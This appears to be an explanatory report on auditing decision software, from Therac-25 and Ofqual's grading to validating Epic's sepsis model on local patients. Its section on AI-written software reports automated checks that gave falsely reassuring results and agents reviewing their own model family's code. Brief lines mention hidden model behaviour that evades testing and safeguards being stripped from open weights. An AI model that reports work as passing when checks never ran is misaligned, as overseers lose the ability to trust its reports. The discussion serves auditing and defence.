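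The same shortcut can cause the opposite error. A low platelet count is a warning sign, so a line that added points for a count below 100 would add them for every patient without a result. Mismatched units can also produce wrong scores. Some laboratories report lactate in millimoles per litre and others in milligrams per decilitre, which gives a number about nine times as large. A healthy patient with a lactate of 1.0 millimoles per litre could therefore be recorded as 9 and get 15 points. A patient with a fast heart rate, low blood pressure and high lactate but no fever scores exactly 60, which does not trigger an alert, so a manual for nurses that gives 60 as the alert threshold would be wrong.

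Doctors have to decide what the program should do about a missing lactate result, because the code can't show which choice is right. The program could mark the score as incomplete, assume a typical value or reuse yesterday's result. With a learned model, the inspector also needs to see how the developer prepared the training data, which the code that runs the model may not show. If a zero meant "not tested" in those records, the model may have learned to treat it that way, and the zero may do no harm. If the developer filled the blanks with typical values, a zero for a missing result at the hospital is a serious error.

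### The Therac-25 overdoses

Real medical software has had silent defaults too. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, could replace a very low dose entered by the operator with a stored value, without any notice on the screen. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced together this fault and much worse ones from lawsuits and regulators' files. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine massively overdosed six patients in the US and Canada, three of whom died from the overdose or related complications.

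Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, which could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, using about 100 times as much current as in electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the X-ray current came on without the target in place, it could severely burn a patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware circuits to prevent this. On the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software that one person had written.

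Two patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses in 1986 because the software missed a quick correction by the operator. Both times she entered "x" for X-ray, then changed it to "e" for electrons. By then the software had begun to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. It cleared a flag too early, so it stopped checking for changes almost as soon as it had started. If she finished the correction within those eight seconds, the screen showed an electron treatment and the turntable moved to match, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

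The overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. While the operator set up a treatment, the program repeatedly added one to a variable and checked the turntable only if that variable was not zero. The variable occupied a single byte, which could hold no value above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment. A reader who knew the size of a byte could have found this fault by reading the code. The Tyler fault would have been much harder to find, because it depended on the timing of several tasks that ran at once.

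AECL kept telling hospitals that overdoses could not happen. When the physicist at the first hospital asked in 1985 whether the machine could fail to spread its beam, AECL's engineers took three days to reply that it could not. After the second accident, the company blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It told hospitals that its repair had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Staff at Yakima reported a suspicious burn in January 1986, a year before the overdose there that investigators later explained. AECL replied with two pages of reasons why the machine could not have caused the burn and said there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere. The first overdose at Tyler came less than a month later. A Yakima physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out a malfunction because of the claimed improvement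 in safety.

Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, worked out what was wrong without seeing any code. He and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they could produce the error at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. The company's quality assurance manager had told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they asked about this, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. In 1987 the users requested the source code, and AECL refused. The manager said that two outside experts had reviewed the software, but he could not name them.

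AECL eventually hired a consultant to inspect the code. The consultant found no faulty path in the routines that spread the beam and set its energy, but could not be confident in them because the code was complex and time was short. AECL therefore added hardware interlocks that worked independently of the computer, which seems the right response to an inconclusive inspection. The Therac-20 had the same editing fault as the Therac-25, but its hardware circuits limited the consequences to blown fuses. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, her retrospective 30 years later, that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls those too.

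### Houston's teacher ratings

AECL's customers saw none of its code, but even an expert who saw some of the code behind Houston's teacher ratings could not check the results. Between 2011 and 2015, the city's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS that estimates how much each teacher contributes to growth in students' test scores. The teachers' union sued, and the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas sets out the facts. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective on these scores. SAS withheld its code from both the district and the teachers. The district admitted that it neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them, and conceded that teachers could not recalculate their own scores. The teachers' expert had far more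 access to the code than a teacher would get, but could not recalculate the scores either.

According to the expert, the scores would stay a "black box" without SAS's equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions. Even with all of those, a teacher could not have checked a score, because each score depended on other teachers' data. In a much simpler model of this kind, four teachers' classes gain 10, 12, 14 and 16 points, and each teacher's score is the difference from the average of 13. The teacher whose class gained 12 gets −1. If the 16 is a typing error for 8, the true average is 11 and that teacher should have got +1, but the teacher's own records would not show the mistake. The district told its teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying to run the whole analysis again, which might change everyone else's scores. An inspector in such a case would need the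 code, the settings for that year's run and the data on every teacher in the comparison.

EVAAS sorted teachers into categories by fixed cut-offs, so a teacher at −2.01 received a worse rating than one at −1.99. The district also argued that nobody needs to reproduce a score "down to the last decimal point", but an inspector who reproduces scores only to within a tenth of a point has not checked the ratings of teachers close to a cut-off. Before the inspection, the buyer and seller should agree on how closely the outputs must match, based on what happens to people on either side of a cut-off.

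The court allowed the teachers to proceed with their claim that the district had denied them due process. It relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested. The court treated whether SAS calculated a score correctly as a separate question from whether the score measures good teaching. The teachers lost on the second question because the law lets governments use imprecise tools. The court also reasoned that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and keep the trade secret protected. The two sides settled that October, and SAS kept its secrets. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" scores as grounds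 for dismissal.

### England's exam grades in 2020

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, was much more open about its grading algorithm but still had to withdraw it within days. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how Ofqual worked out grades after the government cancelled the summer exams because of COVID-19. For each subject at each school, the model took previous years' grades and adjusted them for any difference in earlier attainment between past and current students. This gave a predicted number of each grade, which the model then assigned according to the teachers' ranking of their students.

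Suppose the model predicts two As and six Bs for a class of 20. The student ranked third gets a B, even if the teacher submitted an A. Anyone could work this out from the published description without seeing a line of code. (For very small groups, the model gave more weight to the grades that teachers had submitted.)

Students received their A-level grades on 13 August. Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review* reports that the algorithm had lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England by at least one grade. Ofqual dropped the calculation on 17 August, according to the government's guidance *Taking exams during the coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (2020). Students got the grade their teachers had submitted, unless the calculated one was higher.

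Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of its predictions were within one grade of the student's actual result, which Ofqual considered broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking. The figures excluded schools with fewer than 10 entries in a subject. Under this measure, a B for a student who deserved an A was accurate, but a student can lose a university place over one grade.

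The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) reviewed the grading models that all four UK nations used in summer 2020, none of which won the public's confidence. The regulators published technical documents on results day but did not give full details of the method beforehand, partly because time was short and they did not want to make students anxious. They also did little to check individual results, although the review considered it predictable that some students would get grades very different from their teachers' predictions. Ofqual published some of its code in December 2020, but Education Business' *Code used to calculate qualification grades in summer 2020 published* (2020) explains that this was not the final code, because each exam board had to produce a version that would run on its own computers.

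The published method made it easy to see why a student at a school with weak past results might object, but it came out too late for anyone to change the grades before students saw them. Most of the public's complaints were about what Ofqual had designed the model to do, so even a perfect inspection of the code would not have resolved them. An exam authority with a similar plan should publish the method and a few worked examples of individual students months before the results, when these matter more than the code.

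### What reading code cannot settle

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. It isn't sufficient partly because people reading the code can miss errors. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming error in code anyone could read, yet it went unnoticed for two years. Leading commercial tools designed to find that kind of error missed it too. Disclosure is sometimes unnecessary because an authority can commit itself to a rule before making any decisions and later prove mathematically that it followed the rule, without revealing it. But developers have to design the system for this from the start, so the method does little for a hospital with software it has already bought.

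Code inspection also has a mathematical limit, because no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever print a number above 100. If such a checker existed, it could also be used to tell whether any program P finishes or runs forever. A new program could run P with its printing switched off and then print 101, so it would print a number above 100 only if P finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide whether every program finishes. A later theorem by Rice extends the limit to every nontrivial property of what programs do.

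The theorem applies to arbitrary programs, but particular programs can still be easy to check. The short sepsis program has four yes-or-no conditions, so an inspector has only 16 combinations to go through. Kroll and colleagues recommend that developers write programs with such checks in mind. In a later paper, *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), Kroll disputes the idea that software has to be a mystery.

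A neural network's behaviour is determined mostly by its weights, but an inspector can still check the surrounding code, where mistakes in handling units and missing values tend to occur. Theorists have shown that a supplier could give a model hidden behaviour that testing would miss.

### When AI writes the code

AI can now write code faster than people can read it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) mentions a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after the switch to AI agents. A careful reader covering 200 lines an hour would need 75 hours, or nearly two working weeks, to read one week's output of 15,000 lines.

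Ferris and Bonilla's October 2026 study follows a healthcare practice where AI agents built almost all of the platform for scheduling, payroll and help with clinical notes. The woman who ran the project had no formal training in software engineering and could not have written the platform herself. One agent wrote the code, and others reviewed it. She tried out each change on a private copy before approving it, and the agents had no access to the practice's real data. The researchers interviewed her twice and compared what she said with six months of project records.

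She could judge a booking page by using it, but for things she couldn't see, such as backups, she relied on automated checks, and several of these gave misleading results. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly flagged a long-running job as broken and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

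The pass rate in another report covered only the checks that returned a result. If 10 of 100 planned checks never start and the other 90 pass, this method gives a pass rate of 100%. A buyer who receives a test report with no failures should ask how many checks were supposed to run.

The operator dealt with this by recreating a failure on purpose to see whether the test caught it. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said. A hospital can ask a seller for the same demonstration, such as deleting a patient's lactate result to see whether any check flags the missing value.

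Ferris and Bonilla found that the project's checks covered 69 of 84 items in published security standards, but they note that this doesn't show the platform was secure. The study covers a single case, and the operator who describes the system of checks helped create it. The agents that reviewed the code came from the same model family as the one that wrote it, so they may have shared its blind spots. AI review makes inspection much cheaper, but a buyer would do well to use a different company's model from the one that wrote the code, and to have a person confirm the important findings.

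### What each part of a release lets outsiders check

Developers use the word "open" for releases that contain very different things.

| Released | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Code that runs the model | How the software handles units, missing values and thresholds |
| Weights | How the model responds to any number of the outsider's own cases, on a copy that does not change |
| Training code | Which outcome the model learned to predict, which cases the developer dropped, how it filled blanks |
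| Training data | Whose records they were, how reliable the answers were, whether they included the test cases |

The weights are the most useful part of an open release for a hospital that wants to test a model. With them, the hospital can run thousands of records on its own computers without sending patient data to the seller, and the seller can't change the model during the test. An auditor can also study the calculations inside the model. But the hospital also needs the code that prepares each record, because a model built for lactate values in one unit will give meaningless results if it receives them in another.

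An outsider who also has the training code and data can retrain the model. Training involves random choices, so the new weights will usually differ from the originals, and it makes more sense to compare the two models' error rates. If the developer reported a sensitivity of 80% and the retrained model reaches only 65% on the same test, something is missing from the release or wrong with the claim.

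### Objections to opening everything

R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* suggests that governments could require public source code, variable weights and anonymised training data for any algorithm that informs sentencing. The case for this is strong where the state can imprison people. The objections are stronger for hospitals and schools, but different objections apply to different parts of a release.

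A company that loses its code to a competitor may lose its business, so a hospital that asks for the code to be published will often get no access at all. But trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse a named expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The hospital should ask for a confidential inspection and for the right to publish the conclusions, so that other hospitals can use them.

The risk that disclosure will help people misuse a system depends on the kind of system. Kroll and colleagues give the example of tax cheats who learn which signs trigger an audit and then avoid them. Similarly, a student who knows that an essay marker rewards length can pad an essay, so an exam authority has some reason to keep the details of its marking software from candidates. Gaming is less of a concern for a model that detects sepsis, because a patient can't easily fake a heart rate. Open weights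 also carry a risk that open code for a simple score does not, because the developer can't recall them and other people can retrain a general language model to remove its safeguards. That risk matters because such a model can discuss almost anything, but it is very small for a model that only produces a number between 0 and 100.

Publishing training data can violate privacy, because the data may be patients' records or children's essays. Removing names often isn't enough to hide who people are, and the law may forbid publication anyway. Controlled access is a reasonable compromise. Education Business reports that after the 2020 grading, Ofqual planned to let accredited researchers study its data through a secure government service.

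The most practical objection to Buterin's argument for openness is that people may not look at the published code, as happened with Heartbleed. Publishing code costs a developer little compared with a proper inspection, which needs someone who understands both the software and the medicine or marking it is used for. Several hospitals that use the same product could share the cost of that inspector because they all run the same code, and each would need to check only its own settings and data.

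## Testing a clinical prediction tool on a hospital's own patients

A shared inspector can't measure how well a prediction tool works on each hospital's patients, so every hospital has to test that itself. Epic's sepsis model is the best-documented example. Epic released version 1 in 2018 and a rebuilt version 2 in 2022. Both give each adult patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

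Hundreds of hospitals had adopted version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers tested it thoroughly. In 2021, a University of Michigan team reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which only 843 involved sepsis, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, objecting that the researchers had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team. A higher threshold would have caused fewer false alarms, but it could not have caught more than 33% of the cases.

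Version 1's AUROC also ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A sepsis model built at Duke University's hospitals generalized better. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it in four emergency departments in another health system and found AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.96.

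A hospital can find out which kind of model it has bought by testing it for a few months. The hospital first writes down what counts as sepsis and which score will trigger an alert, then runs the software on live patients with the output hidden. Afterwards it checks whether the score added anything to what doctors already suspected, examines the results for separate groups of patients, and counts the alerts before deciding whether to switch them on.

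### Deciding what counts as sepsis

No single laboratory test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying rules to patient records, and different rules identify different patients. The argument over version 1 was partly about which rules to use. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the 2021 study's senior author accepts that Epic's own analysis isn't wrong, but calls its definition of sepsis imprecise because it is based on billing codes alone.

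Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the choice of sepsis definition matters. They ran version 2 of the model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US, and compared the same scores for 198,494 encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) with three definitions.

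| Definition | Main use | What sets "time zero" | Encounters with sepsis | Median time from arrival to time zero | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | Signs of inflammation, such as fever, with organ dysfunction | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | A culture or antibiotics | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | A culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

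Only scores the model produced before time zero count, so a later time zero makes its task easier. Under SEP-1, time zero comes late and only after the patient has abnormal measurements of the kind the model uses as inputs. Under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, half of the patients reach time zero within 1.7 hours of arrival, when their records contain little data. These differences probably explain much of the spread in the table.

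Alerts were not most reliable under the definition with the highest AUROC. Dutta and colleagues report the AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve), which is roughly the average PPV across all thresholds. It was 0.24 for Sepsis-3 but only 0.16 for SEP-1, whose cases are less than half as common. Because a seller could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94 for this software and a critic could cite 0.85, the hospital should choose its definition before it sees any results.

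Definitions that a computer can apply can also miss patients whose illness nobody recognised. Wong and colleagues point out that the version of Sepsis-3 they used counts only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so a patient with unrecognised sepsis counts as not having had it. The evaluation would then treat an alert for that patient as a false alarm and the absence of an alert as correct. The hospital can find such cases only if doctors read a random sample of charts, including those of patients the software never flagged.

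### Choosing a threshold, and one PPV worked by hand

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers looked for the score at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
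|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity if excluded cases count as missed (calculated) | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

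This was an improvement at every site over version 1, which had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The new results are also in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic itself had measured at three sites. But the same sensitivity required a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so neither site could safely have used the other's threshold.

The PPV for Michigan follows from three of the other figures. Of 10,000 encounters there, 4.1%, or 410, involve sepsis, and the model flags 60% of those, or 246. The other 9,590 do not involve sepsis, and with a specificity of 83% the model wrongly flags 17% of them, or about 1,630. So

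PPV = 246 / (246 + 1,630) = 13%

or about seven false alarms for each true one. MetroHealth has the best AUROC in the table but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis is less than a third as common there.

The 60% covers only the patients with sepsis who remained after exclusions. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. In Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. Out of every 1,000 patients with sepsis, the study excluded 301, and the model flagged 60% of the remaining 699, which is 419. If the excluded patients count as missed, the sensitivity is about 42%. Wong and colleagues do not report this figure or the others in the table's last row,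 which are calculated from their published results.

Epic could reasonably reply that no software can predict sepsis in a patient who already has it on arrival. The 60% figure is a fair measure of prediction, but a hospital planning its sepsis care needs the 42% figure, because it has to find the other patients another way, such as through the triage nurse.

Wong and colleagues chose each threshold using the same patients on whom they then measured specificity and PPV. That works well for comparing sites, and with thousands of cases it makes little difference to the results. But a hospital with 50 cases could make the software look considerably better than it is by picking the threshold that happened to work best on those cases. The hospital should set the threshold using data from earlier months and keep it fixed during the test.

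### Running the score silently

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the software on live cases but hides the output from the people making decisions. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence about performance, equity and safety as a major gap in knowledge about medical AI. Co-author Alex John London argues for judging systems by their test results, which is possible only if someone tests them.

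A test on old records is cheaper but can miss practical problems. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, notes that silent evaluation on live data also tests whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts make the system impractical. For example, a database may list a lactate result under the time when the nurse drew the blood, although the laboratory reported it an hour later. A test on old records would then give the model the result an hour earlier than it would receive it in live use.

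The output has to stay hidden because an alert can change the outcome used to judge it. Suppose the software flags a patient with failing kidneys and no infection. The doctor sees the alert, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. The patient now meets the definition of sepsis, so the alert counts as correct. An alert can also lead to treatment so early that the patient's organs never fail, and then a useful warning counts as a false alarm.

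Wong and colleagues could not run version 2 silently because the four health systems relied on sepsis alerts in daily care. They acknowledge that showing the alerts may have inflated the model's accuracy, but note that the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which is reassuring. The comparison between versions was also slightly uneven, since doctors saw version 2's alerts while version 1 ran in the background. The gap between the versions is probably too large for this difference alone to explain.

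Dutta and colleagues did keep the scores hidden. So did Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), who studied three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The hospitals used version 2 without adjusting it to their own patients, at the threshold of 25 that Epic suggested for an initial evaluation. Over 11 weeks they recorded 31,951 hospitalisations, 1,049 of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86, the sensitivity 62% and the specificity 88%.

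A smaller hospital needs longer. If it sees 20 patients a day and 3.3% of them develop sepsis, as at Tufts, it will take about five months to collect 100 cases. Even then, a sensitivity of 62% would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points.

Silent trials also vary in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them among 891 articles. Nearly all reported figures such as the AUROC, but far fewer described checking the software's output against what was actually wrong with the patients. The review also found no formal guidelines for running a silent trial, which its corresponding author, Lana Tikhomirov, calls concerning in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). If a seller mentions a successful silent trial at another hospital, the buyer should ask who decided which patients had sepsis, and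 how.

### What the doctors already knew

A sepsis alert is of little use if it arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics. Version 1 was prone to such late alerts because its inputs included antibiotic orders, so a doctor who suspected sepsis could raise the score by ordering them. In the 2021 Michigan study, only 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had not received antibiotics promptly.

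To check for this, a hospital can discard every score that came after the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis and recalculate the results. Dutta and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this reduced version 1's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Version 2's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. For the patients it correctly flagged, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

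Dutta and colleagues ran a similar check. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. This was almost guaranteed, because under that definition a culture or antibiotics already set time zero, and scores after time zero never counted. Using the first lactate order as the cutoff is a harder test, since a doctor may well order lactate before doing anything else. With that cutoff, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

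Some of that fall may mean that the model depends on doctors' suspicions, since a lactate result can raise the score. But the mix of patients probably changed too. In the same analysis the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which would be strange if the model had only lost useful information. The rise would make sense if most of the remaining patients had lactate ordered at some point. Sepsis is more common in such a group, which raises the PPV, and nearly everyone in it looks ill, which makes them harder to rank.

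Another result from the study supports this explanation. About two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUROC was again 0.75, without any restriction on lactate orders. Much of the 0.89 therefore comes from comparing patients with sepsis to patients with problems such as a sprained ankle, whom doctors can tell apart without software. A hospital that wants alerts for its wards should calculate the AUROC for patients on its wards.

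### Checking separate groups of patients

The Tufts results by age show why a hospital should look at more than one figure for each group.

| Age | Hospitalisations | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 35% | 99% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 59% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 67% | 68% | 0.75 |

The AUROC is highest for the youngest patients, yet the model missed 35 of their 54 sepsis cases. It usually ranked young patients with sepsis above other young patients, but most of the patients with sepsis never scored as high as the threshold of 25. With only 54 cases, the sensitivity of 35% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of the hospitalisations but about 60% of the false alarms. The hospitals could consider separate thresholds by age, although a higher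 threshold for older patients would miss more sepsis cases in the group where sepsis is most common.

Performance also depends on where in the hospital the patient is. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the decline to the higher and more uniform risk among sicker patients. A hospital could reasonably turn the alerts on in its emergency department and leave them off in intensive care.

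None of these studies found large differences by sex or race once the researchers accounted for the underlying rate of sepsis. But the definition leaves out cases that doctors didn't recognise, which could hide a difference. If doctors miss sepsis more often in one group of patients, the software's failures to flag those cases won't be counted. When doctors review a sample of charts, they should read enough from each group to check for this.

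### Counting the alerts

With the threshold of 25, the model flagged about 4,480 hospitalisations at the Tufts hospitals in 77 days. That is 58 patients a day, of whom about eight had sepsis. If a nurse needed ten minutes to assess each flagged patient, the alerts would take almost ten hours of nursing time a day.

The true workload would probably be higher, because this method counts each patient only once, no matter how many alerts they set off. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also tested the scores as a nurse would see them during a patient's stay. Each hour, starting with the second, they took the highest recent score and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means 24 false alarms for each true one, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

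The per-patient method favors the model in two ways. For a patient with sepsis, it uses the highest score from the eight hours before the sepsis began. If the model raises a false alarm on Monday and the patient develops sepsis on Thursday, Monday's alarm isn't counted. For a patient without sepsis, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but the median length of those stays was only 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, which leaves little time for a false alarm.

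Other hospitals saw a smaller drop. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for individual scores over eight hours, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 over four. The Tufts analysis left out the first two hours and averaged separate results for each hour of the stay, so it mostly compared patients who had been in hospital equally long. The Tufts hospitals also hadn't adjusted the model to their own patients. These choices may explain much of the gap, but they don't show which result a new hospital should expect.

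Hospitals often try to reduce the burden of alerts by muting further ones for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the software with muting on.

In Wong and colleagues' study, staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours, but only four to eight to find one who develops it at any time during the stay. The model may be accurate enough for choosing which patients to observe more closely, even where it is too inaccurate to justify interrupting a nurse.

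### How a good AUROC can hide a failure

Epic also sells a score that predicts which primary care patients will overdose or be diagnosed with opioid use disorder within a year. *External Validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (Hooker, Rossom and colleagues, 2026) tested the score on 704,764 patients in three health systems. The AUROC was 0.815, which the researchers call excellent. But of the 2,362 patients who later overdosed or were diagnosed, the score had classed only 185 as high risk, a sensitivity of 8%.

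| | Had an event | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 185 | 2,480 | 2,665 |
| Not high risk | 2,177 | 699,926 | 702,103 |
| Total | 2,362 | 702,406 | 704,768 |

(The published counts add up to four more than the stated number of patients.)

Both figures can be true because the AUROC does not depend on the threshold, which was so high that fewer than four patients in 1,000 exceeded it. Most patients who later had an event ranked above most patients who didn't, but they were still below the threshold, so their doctors saw nothing unusual.

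A lower threshold would not make the score useful. An AUROC of 0.815 is compatible with, for example, a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 78%. The score would then identify about 1,650 of the 2,362 patients who had an event, but it would also flag about 154,500 who did not. Because only about three patients in 1,000 have an event, the PPV would be roughly 1%.

Filter's *Primary Care "Opioid Risk Scores" Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* reports that Epic designed the threshold so that about one in ten flagged patients would have an event, and that Hooker considers even that rate to mean too many false alarms for clinical practice. In the three health systems, one in 14 flagged patients had an event. A false alarm from this score can also do more harm than one about sepsis. Nicole Fitzgerald, a Columbia University researcher not involved in the study, told Filter that a wrongly flagged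 patient could face stigma or be denied pain treatment.

### Deciding whether to switch it on

A hospital can turn these results into a decision by asking how many false alarms it would accept in order to catch one more case. Call that number w. The benefit of the alerts, measured in cases caught, is then

true alerts − false alerts / w

Decision curve analysis, which Dutta and colleagues used, applies the same idea. For the 10,000 encounters in Michigan, there are 246 true alerts and 1,630 false ones. If the hospital would accept ten false alarms per case, the benefit is 246 − 1,630/10 = 83, and the alerts are worth having. If it would accept only five, the benefit is 246 − 1,630/5 = −80, and the hospital would be better off without them. The break-even point is 1,630/246, or about 6.6 false alarms per case.

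The alerts also have to do better than the hospital's existing methods. Suppose its nurses' checklist finds 200 of the same cases with 1,000 false alarms. If ten false alarms offset the benefit of finding one case, the checklist has a benefit of 200 − 1,000/10 = 100. This is higher than the software's benefit, even though the checklist finds fewer cases.

This calculation treats every true alert as useful. If an alert about a patient who is already on antibiotics is worth no more than a false alarm, only 183 of the 6,971 patients flagged in the 2021 Michigan study count as useful alerts, and the break-even point rises to about 37 false alarms per useful alert, which few hospitals would accept. Version 2 seems good enough to test in most emergency departments, but Dutta and colleagues found that its PPV did not pass 50% at any threshold, and they saw a net benefit only where false alarms do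 little harm. The hospital should settle on w before the results arrive, because people who have spent six months installing a system tend to become more tolerant of its false alarms.

### What a randomised trial adds

A silent trial cannot show whether the alerts help anyone, since nobody sees them. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 article on software that helps diagnose disease from tissue samples, likewise says that silent use can't directly show a reduction in workload.

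Comparing patients before and after a hospital starts using a tool is an unreliable way to test it. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. They warn that staff watching for sepsis may also find milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 sepsis patients die in the year before the alerts. The next year there are again 20 deaths, but staff also diagnose 50 mild cases they would previously have missed. The death rate falls from 20% to 13%, and the odds of death fall by 38%, although the alerts have not saved anyone.

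Random assignment avoids this problem because the hospital looks for sepsis in the same way in both groups. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (2022), Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth in 2019 to usual care, either alone or with a sepsis flag and a message to the pharmacist. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* confirms that the alerts came from Epic. Patients in the alert group typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the usual-care group. Over the next 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the usual-care group.

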